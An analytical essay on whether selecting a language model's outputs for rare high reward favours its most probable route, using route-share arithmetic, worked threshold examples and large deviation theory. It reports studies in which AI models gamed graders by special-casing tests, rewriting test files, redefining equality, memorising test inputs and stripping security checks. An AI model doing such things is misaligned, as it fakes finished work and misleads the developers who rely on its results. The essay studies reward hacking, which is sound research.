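# Does filtering a model for rare high reward select the likeliest route to that reward?

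## What is being filtered, and the claim to be tested

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a correct answer one time and nonsense the next. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over sequences of text. Developers usually change that distribution by scoring outputs, with human raters or a program, and then either keeping only the outputs that score well or training the model to produce more like them.

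Suppose a developer keeps only outputs that reach a score the model rarely reaches. One argument holds that the kept outputs will mostly show the behaviour that was the model's most likely way of reaching that score before filtering, and that on hard tasks this behaviour will often be a trick that fools the grader. The argument conflates several claims, some about probability and some about how graders fail.

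### The base model, the score and the routes between them

The *base model* is the model before any selection or training on the score in question. Engineers often reserve the term for a model fresh from pretraining on internet text, but here a chatbot that has already been tuned several times is still the base model for the next round. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a standard model gives some positive probability to every finite sequence its vocabulary allows, so a behaviour can be possible but too rare to expect in any practical number of draws.

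The *score*, or reward, is the number a grader gives an output. *True quality* is how well the output does what the designers want, whatever its score. It is something of an idealisation, since researchers can only approximate it with independently written tests or expert review, which have faults of their own. Some faults in a score don't affect selection. Wahi gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every output's true quality. Every score is wrong, but the outputs are still ranked correctly, so picking the top scorer still picks the best output.

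Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function, is_prime, that decides whether a whole number is prime. The developer grades it with unit tests, small programs that each call the function on a fixed input and check the answer. The score is the fraction of tests that pass, while true quality is whether the function gives the right answer for any number a user might try. If the tests cover only 2, 7, 9 and 20, a program that looks for divisors gets full marks, but so does one that returns "prime" for 2 and 7 and "not prime" for everything else, even though it gets 3 wrong.

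The second program *special-cases* the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, use the term for code that checks for the specific test being run and returns the result needed to pass it. They found three other kinds of cheating among models of that year: rewriting the test files, redefining the equality operator so that every comparison came out true, and counting the calls to a function so as to give different answers to the same input. In larger software projects, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), special-cased code branches on sample inputs, expected strings or local file paths. The *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025) leaves a file of test cases in the agent's working directory, so a submission can also read the answers directly from that file.

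A *route* is a class of outputs that reach a score in the same general way, such as solving the problem or special-casing the tests. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs, so a route can be much more probable than any single output in it. Suppose the base model can write a correct is_prime in a thousand different forms, each with probability one in a million. The honest route, solving the problem, then has probability one in a thousand. Suppose also that there is only one lookup-table program that passes, with probability one in 100,000. That program would be the likeliest single output to pass, but its route would be a hundred times less probable than the honest one. These comparisons depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between routes, because nothing in the model marks them. If the analyst splits the honest route into a dozen algorithms, each will be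 less probable than the whole.

A *hack* is a route that gets a high score without doing the intended task. It need not be intentional, though in practice the less deliberate cases are hard to classify. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run one suite of tests, which checked each feature by itself. The researchers held back a second suite, which combined the same features as a real user would. The visible pass rate is the score, and the hidden pass rate is a proxy for true quality. Every model could bring the visible rate close to its maximum on every task, but the hidden rate was lower, and the gap varied widely. On the largest tasks, the worst gap reached 100 percentage points. One agent had produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of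 memorised test inputs. In other cases, the features worked alone but failed to share data with one another. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, though a sceptic could fairly call the second unfinished work.

Reward hacking is almost always possible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of behaviour raises the expected value of one while lowering the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner values it less. They proved that when every randomised way of behaving is available, two reward functions that rank behaviour differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. The claim about filtering depends on how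 probable a particular hack is for a particular model on a particular task, which the theorem does not address.

Those probabilities depend on the task as well as the model, and they can vary enormously from task to task. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's model o3 and found hacking in 0.7% of runs across its HCAST task suite, but in every run of one task from another suite, RE-Bench. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several possible reasons for the difference between the suites, including that the RE-Bench tasks showed the model the whole scoring function and that they may have been harder.

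### Filtering, and how far it moves a model

*Threshold filtering* keeps an output only if its score is at least some value t. The developer draws an output from the base model, grades it, discards it if it falls short and draws again. In the language of probability, this conditions the base model on the event that the score reaches t. If p(y) is the base model's probability for an output y, then an output that reaches the threshold gets the new probability

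p(y | score ≥ t) = p(y) / P(score ≥ t),

and an output that falls short gets zero. P(score ≥ t) is the chance that a single draw passes. If one draw in 1,000 passes, the filter multiplies every survivor's probability by 1,000, and the developer pays for about 1,000 draws per kept output. The *route share* of a route is the fraction of the selected outputs that belong to it.

Developers also select in softer ways. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) defines *best-of-n* as drawing n outputs independently from the base model and returning the one with the highest score. *Exponential tilting* keeps every output but multiplies its base probability by exp(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. λ sets the strength of the tilt, and at λ = 0 the base model is unchanged. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also allows negative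 values of λ, for scores that are higher for worse outputs.

To compare such methods, researchers ask how far each one moves the distribution of outputs. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a new distribution q and a base model p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words, it is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of the factor by which q has raised their probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A filter that passes one draw in 1,000 raises every survivor by a factor of 1,000, so its KL divergence from the base model is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. That figure is the same whether the survivors are all honest solutions or all lookup tables. Wahi draws the practical moral that a small move can still do harm, if it concentrates probability on an exploit that was already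 close at hand.

### The claim

The idea behind the claim predates today's language models. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device with a tiny time machine that resets the world unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user wants his mother out of a burning building, so he makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump only discards futures that score badly, and the outcome comes about in a way the user never considered. In a preface added in 2024, Yudkowsky said the example is about the complexity of human values, not AI. The essay also doesn't argue that an explosion was the likeliest way for her to leave the building, a further step needed to turn its warning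 about wishes into a prediction.

Applied to language models, the prediction rests on four premises:

1. Selecting for reward amounts to conditioning the base model on a high score.
2. The conditioned outputs concentrate on one route.
3. That route is the one most probable under the base model, among the routes that reach the score.
4. On hard tasks, that route is often a hack.

The first premise is that the methods developers use to select for high reward are close enough to filtering. This is true by definition of a threshold filter, but developers also use best-of-n, tilting and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Researchers were already debating the premise in December 2022, in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022). (RLHF is reinforcement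 learning from human feedback.) One commenter, davidad, agreed that a training method which always cleared a reward threshold, and otherwise kept the KL divergence as small as possible, would in theory be equivalent to filtering, but he doubted that gradient descent would achieve this.

Premises two and three are easy to confuse, but they are separate claims. The kept outputs might remain a mixture of routes, without concentrating on the most probable one. Someone could also accept that selection settles on a single route but expect that route to be the one that reaches the highest scores, however rare it was initially. Only the third premise links the selected route to the base model's probabilities.

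The fourth premise is about tasks and graders, so probability theory can't settle it. It is appealing because, as a programming problem gets harder, a correct solution becomes less probable, while a table of the expected answers stays about as easy to write. *ImpossibleBench* tests the extreme case, where no correct solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues altered tests to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring that 7 not be prime, and told the models to follow the written task, so every pass is a hack. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one such set of repairs to real software projects and 2.9% of a comparable set of algorithm puzzles, so hacks were sometimes rare even under these conditions. Graders give another reason to take the premise seriously. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n is open to hacking when a learned score tracks true quality only on the model's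 typical outputs, and outputs with rare high scores may well be atypical.

The winning route in this argument is the one most probable under the base model, which need not be the shortest or the easiest to write. A correct is_prime fits in five lines, whereas the memorising compiler in *SpecBench* ran to 2,900. A two-line exploit is still improbable if the base model almost never writes it.

### Why the answer matters

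If all four premises hold, a developer could forecast the result of selection before running it. They would sample the base model, sort the outputs that reach the score by route, and see which route is most common. A low enough rate of hacks would also offer some reassurance. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open language models, reasons that if a training run would need many orders of magnitude more outputs to be likely to include a hack, it is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. If the claim is false, the same measurement could be falsely reassuring. The claim also matters for the choice of method. In the davidad thread, davidad held that filtering preserves the link, present in human text, between answers that look well reasoned and answers that are. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, replied that strong enough filtering can destroy that link too.

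Measuring the base model is hard because the routes of interest are rare. EleutherAI tried to estimate hacking rates too low to observe directly. Its researchers started the model's reasoning with text about exploiting the grader, let the model continue, and corrected for how improbable that opening was. They assumed that, while hacks are very rare, a model is most likely to hack by reasoning about the exploit first and then carrying it out. At the earliest checkpoint, the method gave a rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The method missed most of the probability because most early hacks came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code that fooled the grader. Of the 56 hacks the researchers examined at a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5% had no exploit-related words in the reasoning. The experiment fine-tuned a model on examples of exploits,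 with hints in the problems, so it is not a close match for selection on reward.

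## How much of the filtered output each route supplies

Much of premises two and three is arithmetic. Once each route has a probability under the base model, Bayes' rule gives its exact share of the kept outputs. Whether one route supplies most of them depends on how the grader scores, and partly on how the analyst defines the routes.

### The route-share identity

Sort every possible output into routes so that each output belongs to exactly one, with a class for plain failures. For the filter to keep an output from route R, two things must happen. The base model must draw from R, which has probability P(R), and the output must then reach the threshold, which has probability P(score ≥ t | R). Multiplying the two and dividing by the overall chance that a draw passes gives

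P(R | score ≥ t) = P(R) × P(score ≥ t | R) / P(score ≥ t).

The left-hand side is the route's share of the filtered output. The denominator is the same for every route, so a route's share is proportional to its base probability times its chance of reaching the threshold t. This is exact for any model and grader, provided some outputs reach t.

The second factor, the route's *pass chance*, is the fraction of the route's base probability that falls on outputs scoring at least t. A fixed set of tests gives a fixed program the same score every time, so the chance comes from variety within the route. For example, some lookup tables have a wrong entry, and some honest programs have a bug. A route gains share if its pass chance is above the overall pass rate and loses share if it is below.

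When comparing two routes, the denominator cancels:

hack share / honest share = [P(hack) / P(honest)] × [pass chance of hacks / pass chance of honest outputs].

Filtering can therefore shift the balance between hacks and honest work only if their pass chances differ.

### When the grader only passes or fails

Suppose that on one programming task the base model solves the problem honestly in 4% of draws, passes the tests with a hack in 1%, and fails them in 95%. Honest solutions and successful hacks have a pass chance of 1, and failures have a pass chance of 0. The filter therefore keeps 5% of draws, of which 80% are honest solutions and 20% are hacks. Filtering makes both routes 20 times more probable and leaves the ratio between them at four to one.

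The honest route still supplies most of the kept outputs, but one in five is a hack, and running the same tests again removes none of the hacks. Making success rarer doesn't change these shares. If the rates were 0.04% for the honest route and 0.01% for the hack, the developer would need an average of 2,000 draws per kept output instead of 20, and 20% of the kept outputs would still be hacks.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this filtered distribution as a training target, with a verifier (a grader that only accepts or rejects) as the filter. Of all distributions that contain only accepted outputs, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues see this as an advantage because the accepted outputs are correct and keep their original variety. If the verifier can be fooled, hacks also keep their original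 proportion relative to the other accepted outputs.

The pass rate doesn't show how much of the filtered output each route supplies. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide outputs into correct, hacked and rejected, and point out that expected reward depends only on the total the verifier accepts. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on automatic checks.) A model with 4% honest solutions and 1% hacks earns the same reward as one with 1% honest solutions and 4% hacks. They also prove that a monitor with access only to the training record, however complete, cannot determine whether any accepted outputs are hacks. Measuring each route's share requires a second, better check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, use a weaker and a stronger verifier to define their classes: a correct output passes both,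 a hack passes only the weaker one, and a failure does not pass the weaker one.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models could cheat by editing the test file as well as the solution file, but because the task is arithmetic, a separate program could easily check the answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, of which about 1.2% were hacks. Since some 97% of attempts passed, filtering can have raised the share of hacks by only about 3% in relative terms, so hacks must have been almost as common among the raw attempts.

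The ratio is constant when outputs are sorted by result, but it can change when they are sorted by what the model tried to do. Suppose one of the 95 percentage points of failure in the worked example is botched hacks. Hack attempts then make up 2% of draws and half of them pass, while honest attempts make up 98% and about 4% of them pass. The kept outputs are still 80% honest and 20% hacked, but hack attempts have risen from 2% of draws to 20% of kept outputs. Both descriptions are correct, but a developer who counts attempts to cheat in raw outputs also needs to know how often those attempts work.

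In some settings, reward hacks rarely succeed. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on synthetic programming-contest problems, found a hacking pattern in 60 (8.6%) of 700 contest answers from its trained model. Most of the 60 had hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs. Only one of them (under 2%) passed the hidden tests, and it also contained a correct general algorithm. Of the other 640 answers, 565 (about 88%) passed. The hacking pattern therefore appeared in only 1 of the 566 passing answers, or 0.18%. The hard-coded answers would presumably have done far better against a grader that ran only the sample cases.

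### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The identity applies to one prompt at a time, and results pooled across tasks can appear to show concentration when there is none. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep drawing programs until one passes the unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. On a single task, further draws can't change the probability that a passing program is wrong, so that probability limits accuracy however many programs are drawn. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises with extra hidden tests. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some models could not have matched the accuracy of a single draw from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

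Yet the share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed to pass. Stroebl and colleagues trace this to the mix of tasks, since the easy ones drop out early and the hard ones remain. In an invented example, half of the tasks are easy, and each draw on them has a 49% chance of an honest solution and a 1% chance of a hack. The other half are hard, with a 1% chance of each. Hacks therefore make up 2% of passing outputs on each easy task and 50% on each hard one, regardless of the number of draws. Among outputs that pass on the first draw, about 4% are hacks, because most of those outputs come from easy tasks. The share is 26% if the developer keeps drawing until every task has one passing output, and about 49% among outputs that pass only on the eleventh draw.

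Difficulty can also change the share of hacks within a task, which is the reasoning behind premise four. If the honest rate in the first example falls from 4% to 0.1% and the hack rate stays at 1%, hacks go from 20% of the kept outputs to 91%. In practice the hack rate may also change. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with built-in exploits, made harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks in Tower of Hanoi and shuffling the 15-Puzzle more. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty, so a rate measured on easy versions would have been too low for the hard ones, although each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs.

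### When the score has many levels

With a graded score, the developer can raise the threshold, and each increase can change the ratio between routes in the filtered output. Suppose 99% of the base model's outputs are honest attempts and 1% are hacks. Scores for each route follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for honest attempts and 2 for hacks. The average hack scores no better than the average honest attempt, but hack scores vary more, as they might if an exploit scored very well when it worked and broke the program when it didn't.

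| Threshold | Chance an honest output reaches it | Chance a hack reaches it | Draws per kept output | Hack share of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 41 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 500 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 2.3% | 3,900 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.62% | 16,000 | over 99% |

At a threshold of 2, a hack is seven times as likely as an honest output to pass the filter, but honest outputs are 99 times as common, so they still make up most of the filtered output. At a threshold of 4, a hack is about 700 times as likely to pass, so most of the filtered output is hacks. The two routes supply equal shares at a threshold of about 3.3.

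Honest work is the most common route in the base model throughout, but hacks have the higher pass chance at every threshold in the table. Both quantities matter, because the route that supplies the most filtered output is the one with the largest product of base probability and pass chance. This is the route by which the base model is most likely to reach the threshold. Premise three is therefore true of threshold filtering if "most probable" means this product, but false if it means the model's most common behaviour.

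The starting proportions matter less as the threshold rises. For two bell curves like these, the wider curve's chance of passing, divided by the narrower one's, grows roughly as 2 × exp(3t²/8), where t is the threshold. If hacks were a hundred times rarer, at one output in 10,000, the two routes would supply equal shares of the filtered output at a threshold of about 4.8 instead of 3.3. The reversal happens even though neither curve has a heavy tail, because one is wider than the other.

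The algebra does not inherently favour hacks. If the honest scores had the wider curve and the hack scores the narrower one, a threshold of 4 would cut the hack share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 70,000. Which group has the wider curve depends on the grader and the task.

Forecasting which route a strict filter will favor is also harder than the claim seems to imply. A developer who graded 10,000 base outputs would expect about 240 to score above 2, twenty above 3 and two or three above 4. The largest of these samples would contain only 7% hacks, which would suggest that honest work has a safe lead. To see hacks outnumber honest outputs directly, the developer would have to draw about as many outputs as the strict filter itself needs, or make assumptions about how quickly high scores become rarer for each route.

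A wider spread has a similar effect outside language models. In Nautilus' *How to Build a Probability Microscope*, the statistician David Steinsaltz describes a network shared by telephone callers, who take one line each, and video gamers, who take five. The two groups use the same number of lines on average, but when the network overloads, the gamers are using about 8% more, because their demand comes in blocks of five and so varies more. This shift is smaller than the one in the table because callers and gamers can both add to the same overload, whereas each output belongs to only one route. Limit theorems give conditions under which a rare event must happen almost entirely in one way.

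### One output or a whole class

A route can supply the largest share of the filtered output because it has many variants, as with the thousand correct forms of is_prime. Ahmed and Singh (2026) illustrate this in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 100 flips, the most likely sequence is all heads, with probability 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. Any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails is about 100 billion times less likely, but there are about 3 × 10²⁵ of them, and their combined probability is 8.7%. Sequences with between 60 and 80 heads account for 98% of the total probability.

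Filtering for a rare score doesn't remove the difference. Let the score be the number of heads, and keep only sequences with at least 90. About 1.6 sequences in a million pass. All heads is still the most likely single sequence among those kept, and it has the best possible score, but it makes up only about one in five billion of them. Three quarters of the kept sequences have exactly 90 heads, because there are far more ways to get 90 heads than to get more than 90.

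Language models can show the same split in a more extreme form. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts, and training data in which one example in a trillion contains one of ten bad outputs instead. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would have a bad output as its most probable one, although random sampling would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws. The researchers found that the most probable response from LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. They attribute this mainly to the large number of valid replies, which leaves each one with little probability.

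The distinction matters for finding hacks. Beam search generates text by approximating a search for the most probable whole output (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). A developer who used it to look for the likeliest passing program might find an exploit that the model always writes identically and conclude that filtering would select it, even though filtered samples might hardly ever contain it. The developer could also overlook a route that supplies most of the passing samples, because if there are thousands of ways to special-case a set of tests, each may be too rare to notice.

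A version of this problem arises in multiple-choice testing. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer and so split its probability, which means a wrong answer with only one common wording may score higher. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes an ideal remedy, adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning and then picking the most likely meaning. Computing a route's share involves the same kind of addition, but there is no standard reference for which ways of passing a test count as the same route.

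### Redrawing the routes

The route that supplies the most kept outputs can depend on how the analyst groups them. In the example with two bell curves, at a threshold of 4, hacks supplied 88% of the kept outputs and honest work 12%. Suppose the analyst divides the hacks into ten equally common kinds with the same spread of scores, such as special-casing the tests, rewriting the test file or redefining equality. Each kind then supplies 8.8%, and honest work, left undivided, becomes the largest single route. The analyst could truthfully report this even though 88% of the kept outputs were hacks.

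Splitting the most common route into smaller ones can also make a less common route rank first. In the pass/fail example, honest solutions supplied 80% of the filtered output and hacks 20%. If the honest solutions use five algorithms equally often and each algorithm counts as a separate route, each supplies 16%, so hacks rank first if they still count as one route.

Subdividing a class does not change its total or its ratio to another fixed class, nor how either changes with the threshold. The ten kinds of hack still add up to 88%, and hacks still outnumber honest outputs by about seven to one. However, subdividing can change which route ranks first and whether the outputs concentrate on one route, as premise two claims. At a threshold of 5, over 99% of kept outputs are hacks, but after the division into ten kinds, no kind supplies more than about 10%. Premises two and three therefore have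 no definite truth value until someone states the grouping. A developer who wants to know how many kept outputs are bad can use the total without identifying a top route.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* shows that if the probability outside a multiple-choice question's listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, reassigning it among the listed answers can't change which one ranks first. Likewise, if an analyst has yet to classify 5% of the kept outputs and the leading route is ten percentage points ahead, classifying the rest can't change which route leads, although splitting the leading route into narrower ones still can.

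In some cases the natural divisions make little difference. Khalifa and colleagues examined the hacks of two models after reinforcement learning on their arithmetic task. One model hacked in 85% of outputs, nearly always by disabling the check in the test file, so dividing its hacks by method would leave one dominant kind. The other hacked in 60% of outputs, always by changing the target number, and in about 7.5% of those hacks it also changed the input numbers. Counting those outputs under both methods would make the shares add up to more than 100%, so the analyst needs a rule that puts each output in one class.

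Such rules are more convincing when the analyst sets them before looking at the results. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), which uses a model's verbal answers to draw inferences about scientific questions, specifies which answers count towards which conclusion before adding up their probabilities. A study of hacking could, for example, define a hack in advance as any output that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set.

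Unlike subdividing one side, moving the boundary between honest work and hacks changes the totals. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined a public collection of coding-agent runs that its creators had filtered to keep only those whose code changes passed the tests. Rajan took 873 changes whose text differed from the reference fix and ran both versions on extra inputs. In 60.7% of cases the two behaved differently on at least one input, and in 19.4% they differed on an input that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes and most of the remaining disagreements to be harmless, such as differences in ordering or formatting. The figure was 6.4% when two AI reviewers both had to call a fix wrong and 10.5% when either one was enough. No human labelled any of the cases.

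The wrong fixes vary. One detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a prewritten table. Another removed security checks from a login component. Both are hacks in the sense used here, though only the first looks deliberate.

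## When a rare event almost surely happens in its most probable way

In the bell-curve example, the winning route depended on how widely each route's scores were spread. *Large deviation theory*, the branch of probability that studies rare outcomes in large systems, gives conditions under which one way of reaching a rare outcome accounts for almost all cases of it simply because the system is large. This is the best mathematical support for premise two, that filtered outputs concentrate on a single route. The strength of that support depends on whether a graded program or proof behaves like a large system with many parts.

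### How small differences in rate become large ones

Toss a fair coin n times. Varadhan (2008), in *Large Deviations*, derives the probability that a fraction x of the tosses come up heads. Apart from factors that change much more slowly with n, it is

exp(−n × I(x)), where I(x) = ln 2 + x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

I(x) is the *rate*. It is zero when x is one half and positive everywhere else, so any other fraction of heads becomes exponentially less likely as the sequence gets longer. The rate is about 0.082 for 70% heads and 0.131 for 75%, and this small difference is multiplied by n.

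| Tosses | Chance of at least 70% heads | Chance of at least 75% heads | Share of the 70% sequences that also reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8% | 2.1% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.0039% | 0.000028% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 8 × 10⁻²² |

A long sequence with at least 70% heads therefore almost always has close to 70%. Rates also determine where the extra heads fall. A sequence of 100 tosses can reach 70 heads with 35 in each half, or with 50 in the first half and 20 in the second. The even split is about 10¹¹ times as likely, because getting all heads in one half is far less likely than getting 35 heads in both.

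Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, gives a general rule called the *contraction principle*. If a rare outcome can happen in several ways, its rate is the smallest of their rates. This is because a sum of K terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large, and a factor of K changes the rate by at most ln(K)/n, which vanishes as n grows. For example, if one way has a rate of 0.08 and another has a rate of 0.10 but starts out a thousand times as likely, the two are equally likely when n is about 345, and at n = 1,000 the first is nearly 500,000 times as likely as the second.

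The mathematician Frank den Hollander's maxim is that a large deviation happens in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways. Touchette (2011), in *A basic introduction to large deviations*, similarly attributes an improbable fluctuation to "the most probable of all improbable fluctuations" that could produce it. Varadhan illustrates the idea with a system that settles in a valley while small random kicks disturb it. Eventually the kicks carry it over the mountains into a deeper valley. Tracing its path back would show that it went almost straight over the lowest pass. Partial climbs along other paths are fairly common, but crossing by a higher pass needs a much rarer run of kicks.

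The most likely way for a rare event to happen need not start with ordinary behaviour. In Nautilus, Steinsaltz describes models of ageing in which a person's vitality drifts downwards at random, and death becomes more likely as it falls. In these models, an exceptionally long life is more likely to come from vitality that happened to stay high than from the usual decline and repeated escapes from death. The usual decline is more common, but so few people survive it for long that they make up little of the oldest group. Hacks overtook honest work in the bell-curve example for the same reason.

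### Cramér's theorem, Sanov's theorem and the Gibbs conditioning principle

The coin is a special case of a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in the 1930s. Draw n numbers independently from a distribution P, and ask how likely their average is to be at least a. In the version that Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, proves, the probability falls like exp(−n × r), where

r = the smallest KL(Q ‖ P) among all distributions Q whose average is at least a.

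Researchers use this same KL divergence to measure how far selection has moved a model. The rate is also the largest value of λa − ln E[exp(λX)] over λ ≥ 0, where X is a single draw from P and E means the average. This second formula is usually easier to compute.

Sanov's theorem covers the full list of frequencies, such as the fraction of n die rolls that landed on each face, as well as the average. The probability that this list falls in a given set decays like exp(−n × r), where r is now the smallest KL divergence from P to any distribution in the set. (The precise statement treats the edge of the set with some care.) Yu shows that if an average defines the set, as in "the mean is at least 4.5", exp(−n × r) is also an upper limit on the probability for every n.

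These theorems give the probability of a rare event. The *Gibbs conditioning principle* describes the system once the event has happened. Given a rare average, each component follows the distribution closest to the original in KL divergence, among those with the required average. Jan Van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved an early version in 1981, and Imre Csiszár proved a more general one in 1984. Amir Dembo and Ofer Zeitouni's textbook *Large Deviations Techniques and Applications* contains a standard treatment.

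The usual example is a fair die rolled many times, where we keep the whole run of rolls only if its average is at least 4.5, instead of the expected 3.5. The distribution closest to the fair die's with an average of 4.5 is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each face k by exp(0.371 × k) and rescales.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
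| Die in the kept runs | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it, and the KL divergence from the fair die is 0.178 nats. Ordinary rolls plus a surplus of sixes could also average 4.5, if 60% of the rolls were ordinary and the other 40% were all sixes, but the divergence would be 0.294 nats. A fair die makes every sequence of 100 rolls equally likely, so we can compare the two patterns by counting sequences. Both patterns total 450, but about 87,000 times as many sequences have 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes as have 50 sixes and 10 of each other face.

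Tel Aviv University's *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015) gives an example with simpler numbers. If the outcomes −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely and the average must be at least 3/7, their frequencies in a long run approach 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, doubling with each step up.

The tilt depends on applying the condition to the whole run. Filtering single rolls to keep only those of at least 4.5 would leave fives and sixes in equal proportions. A filter on the average of a long run keeps some low rolls, because high rolls elsewhere can make up for them. Threshold filtering of a language model's outputs usually resembles the filter on single rolls.

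### Why the principle holds

Yu's proof is short enough to work through using the die example. P denotes the fair die, Q* the tilted die, and Qₙ the distribution of a single roll in the kept runs. The probability that a run of n rolls passes is p.

1. Keeping only the runs that pass moves the distribution of whole runs by ln(1/p) nats, as for any threshold filter.
2. The rolls were independent before filtering, so the divergence of the whole run is at least n times that of a single roll. Hence ln(1/p)/n ≥ KL(Qₙ ‖ P).
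3. Every kept run averages at least 4.5, so Qₙ does too. Since Q* is the closest distribution that does, KL(Qₙ ‖ P) ≥ KL(Q* ‖ P).
4. By Cramér's theorem, ln(1/p)/n approaches KL(Q* ‖ P) as n grows. This squeezes KL(Qₙ ‖ P) towards the same value.
5. KL divergence obeys a version of Pythagoras' theorem here: KL(Qₙ ‖ P) ≥ KL(Qₙ ‖ Q*) + KL(Q* ‖ P). The left side and the last term approach the same value, so KL(Qₙ ‖ Q*) must approach zero.

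A similar identity explains why the closest distribution is a tilt. For any distribution Q with an average of exactly 4.5, KL(Q ‖ P) equals KL(Q ‖ Q*) plus KL(Q* ‖ P), where Q* is the tilted die. The second term is the same for every such Q, and the first is zero only if Q is Q*.

The argument also bounds the error for finite n, since KL(Qₙ ‖ Q*) is at most ln(1/p)/n − KL(Q* ‖ P). The probability that 100 fair rolls average at least 4.5 is roughly 1.5 in a billion, so the error for a single roll is below about 0.025 nats. Cattiaux and Gozlan, in *Deviations Bounds and Conditional Principles for Thin Sets*, credit Csiszár with a similar bound for several rolls at once. In the limit, any fixed number of rolls from a kept run behave like independent rolls of the tilted die.

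### What the theorems assume

The first assumption is that the system has many independent or nearly independent parts. Some dependence is harmless. Touchette works through a sequence of bits in which each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed probability. At 25%, the rate for 70% ones is about 0.028, compared with 0.082 for independent bits. Long streaks make lopsided sequences more likely, but the probability of such sequences still falls exponentially with length. The theory can fail when the dependence never fades, for example if the first bit decides which of two regimes governs the whole sequence. The rate may then depend on how the sequence starts, and the two regimes can compete.

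The score must also be a sum or average over the parts. It can use any numerical feature of each part, such as the value of a roll or whether it was a six. The principle does not directly cover a score that depends only on the worst part, or one in which a single fault cancels everything else.

Large values must also be rare enough that E[exp(λX)] is finite for some positive λ, or Cramér's theorem gives no useful rates. Heavy tails violate this condition. In Touchette's examples with power-law tails, the rate is zero everywhere and therefore uninformative. With such tails, a single extreme term can supply the entire excess, which matters when scores contain large grading errors.

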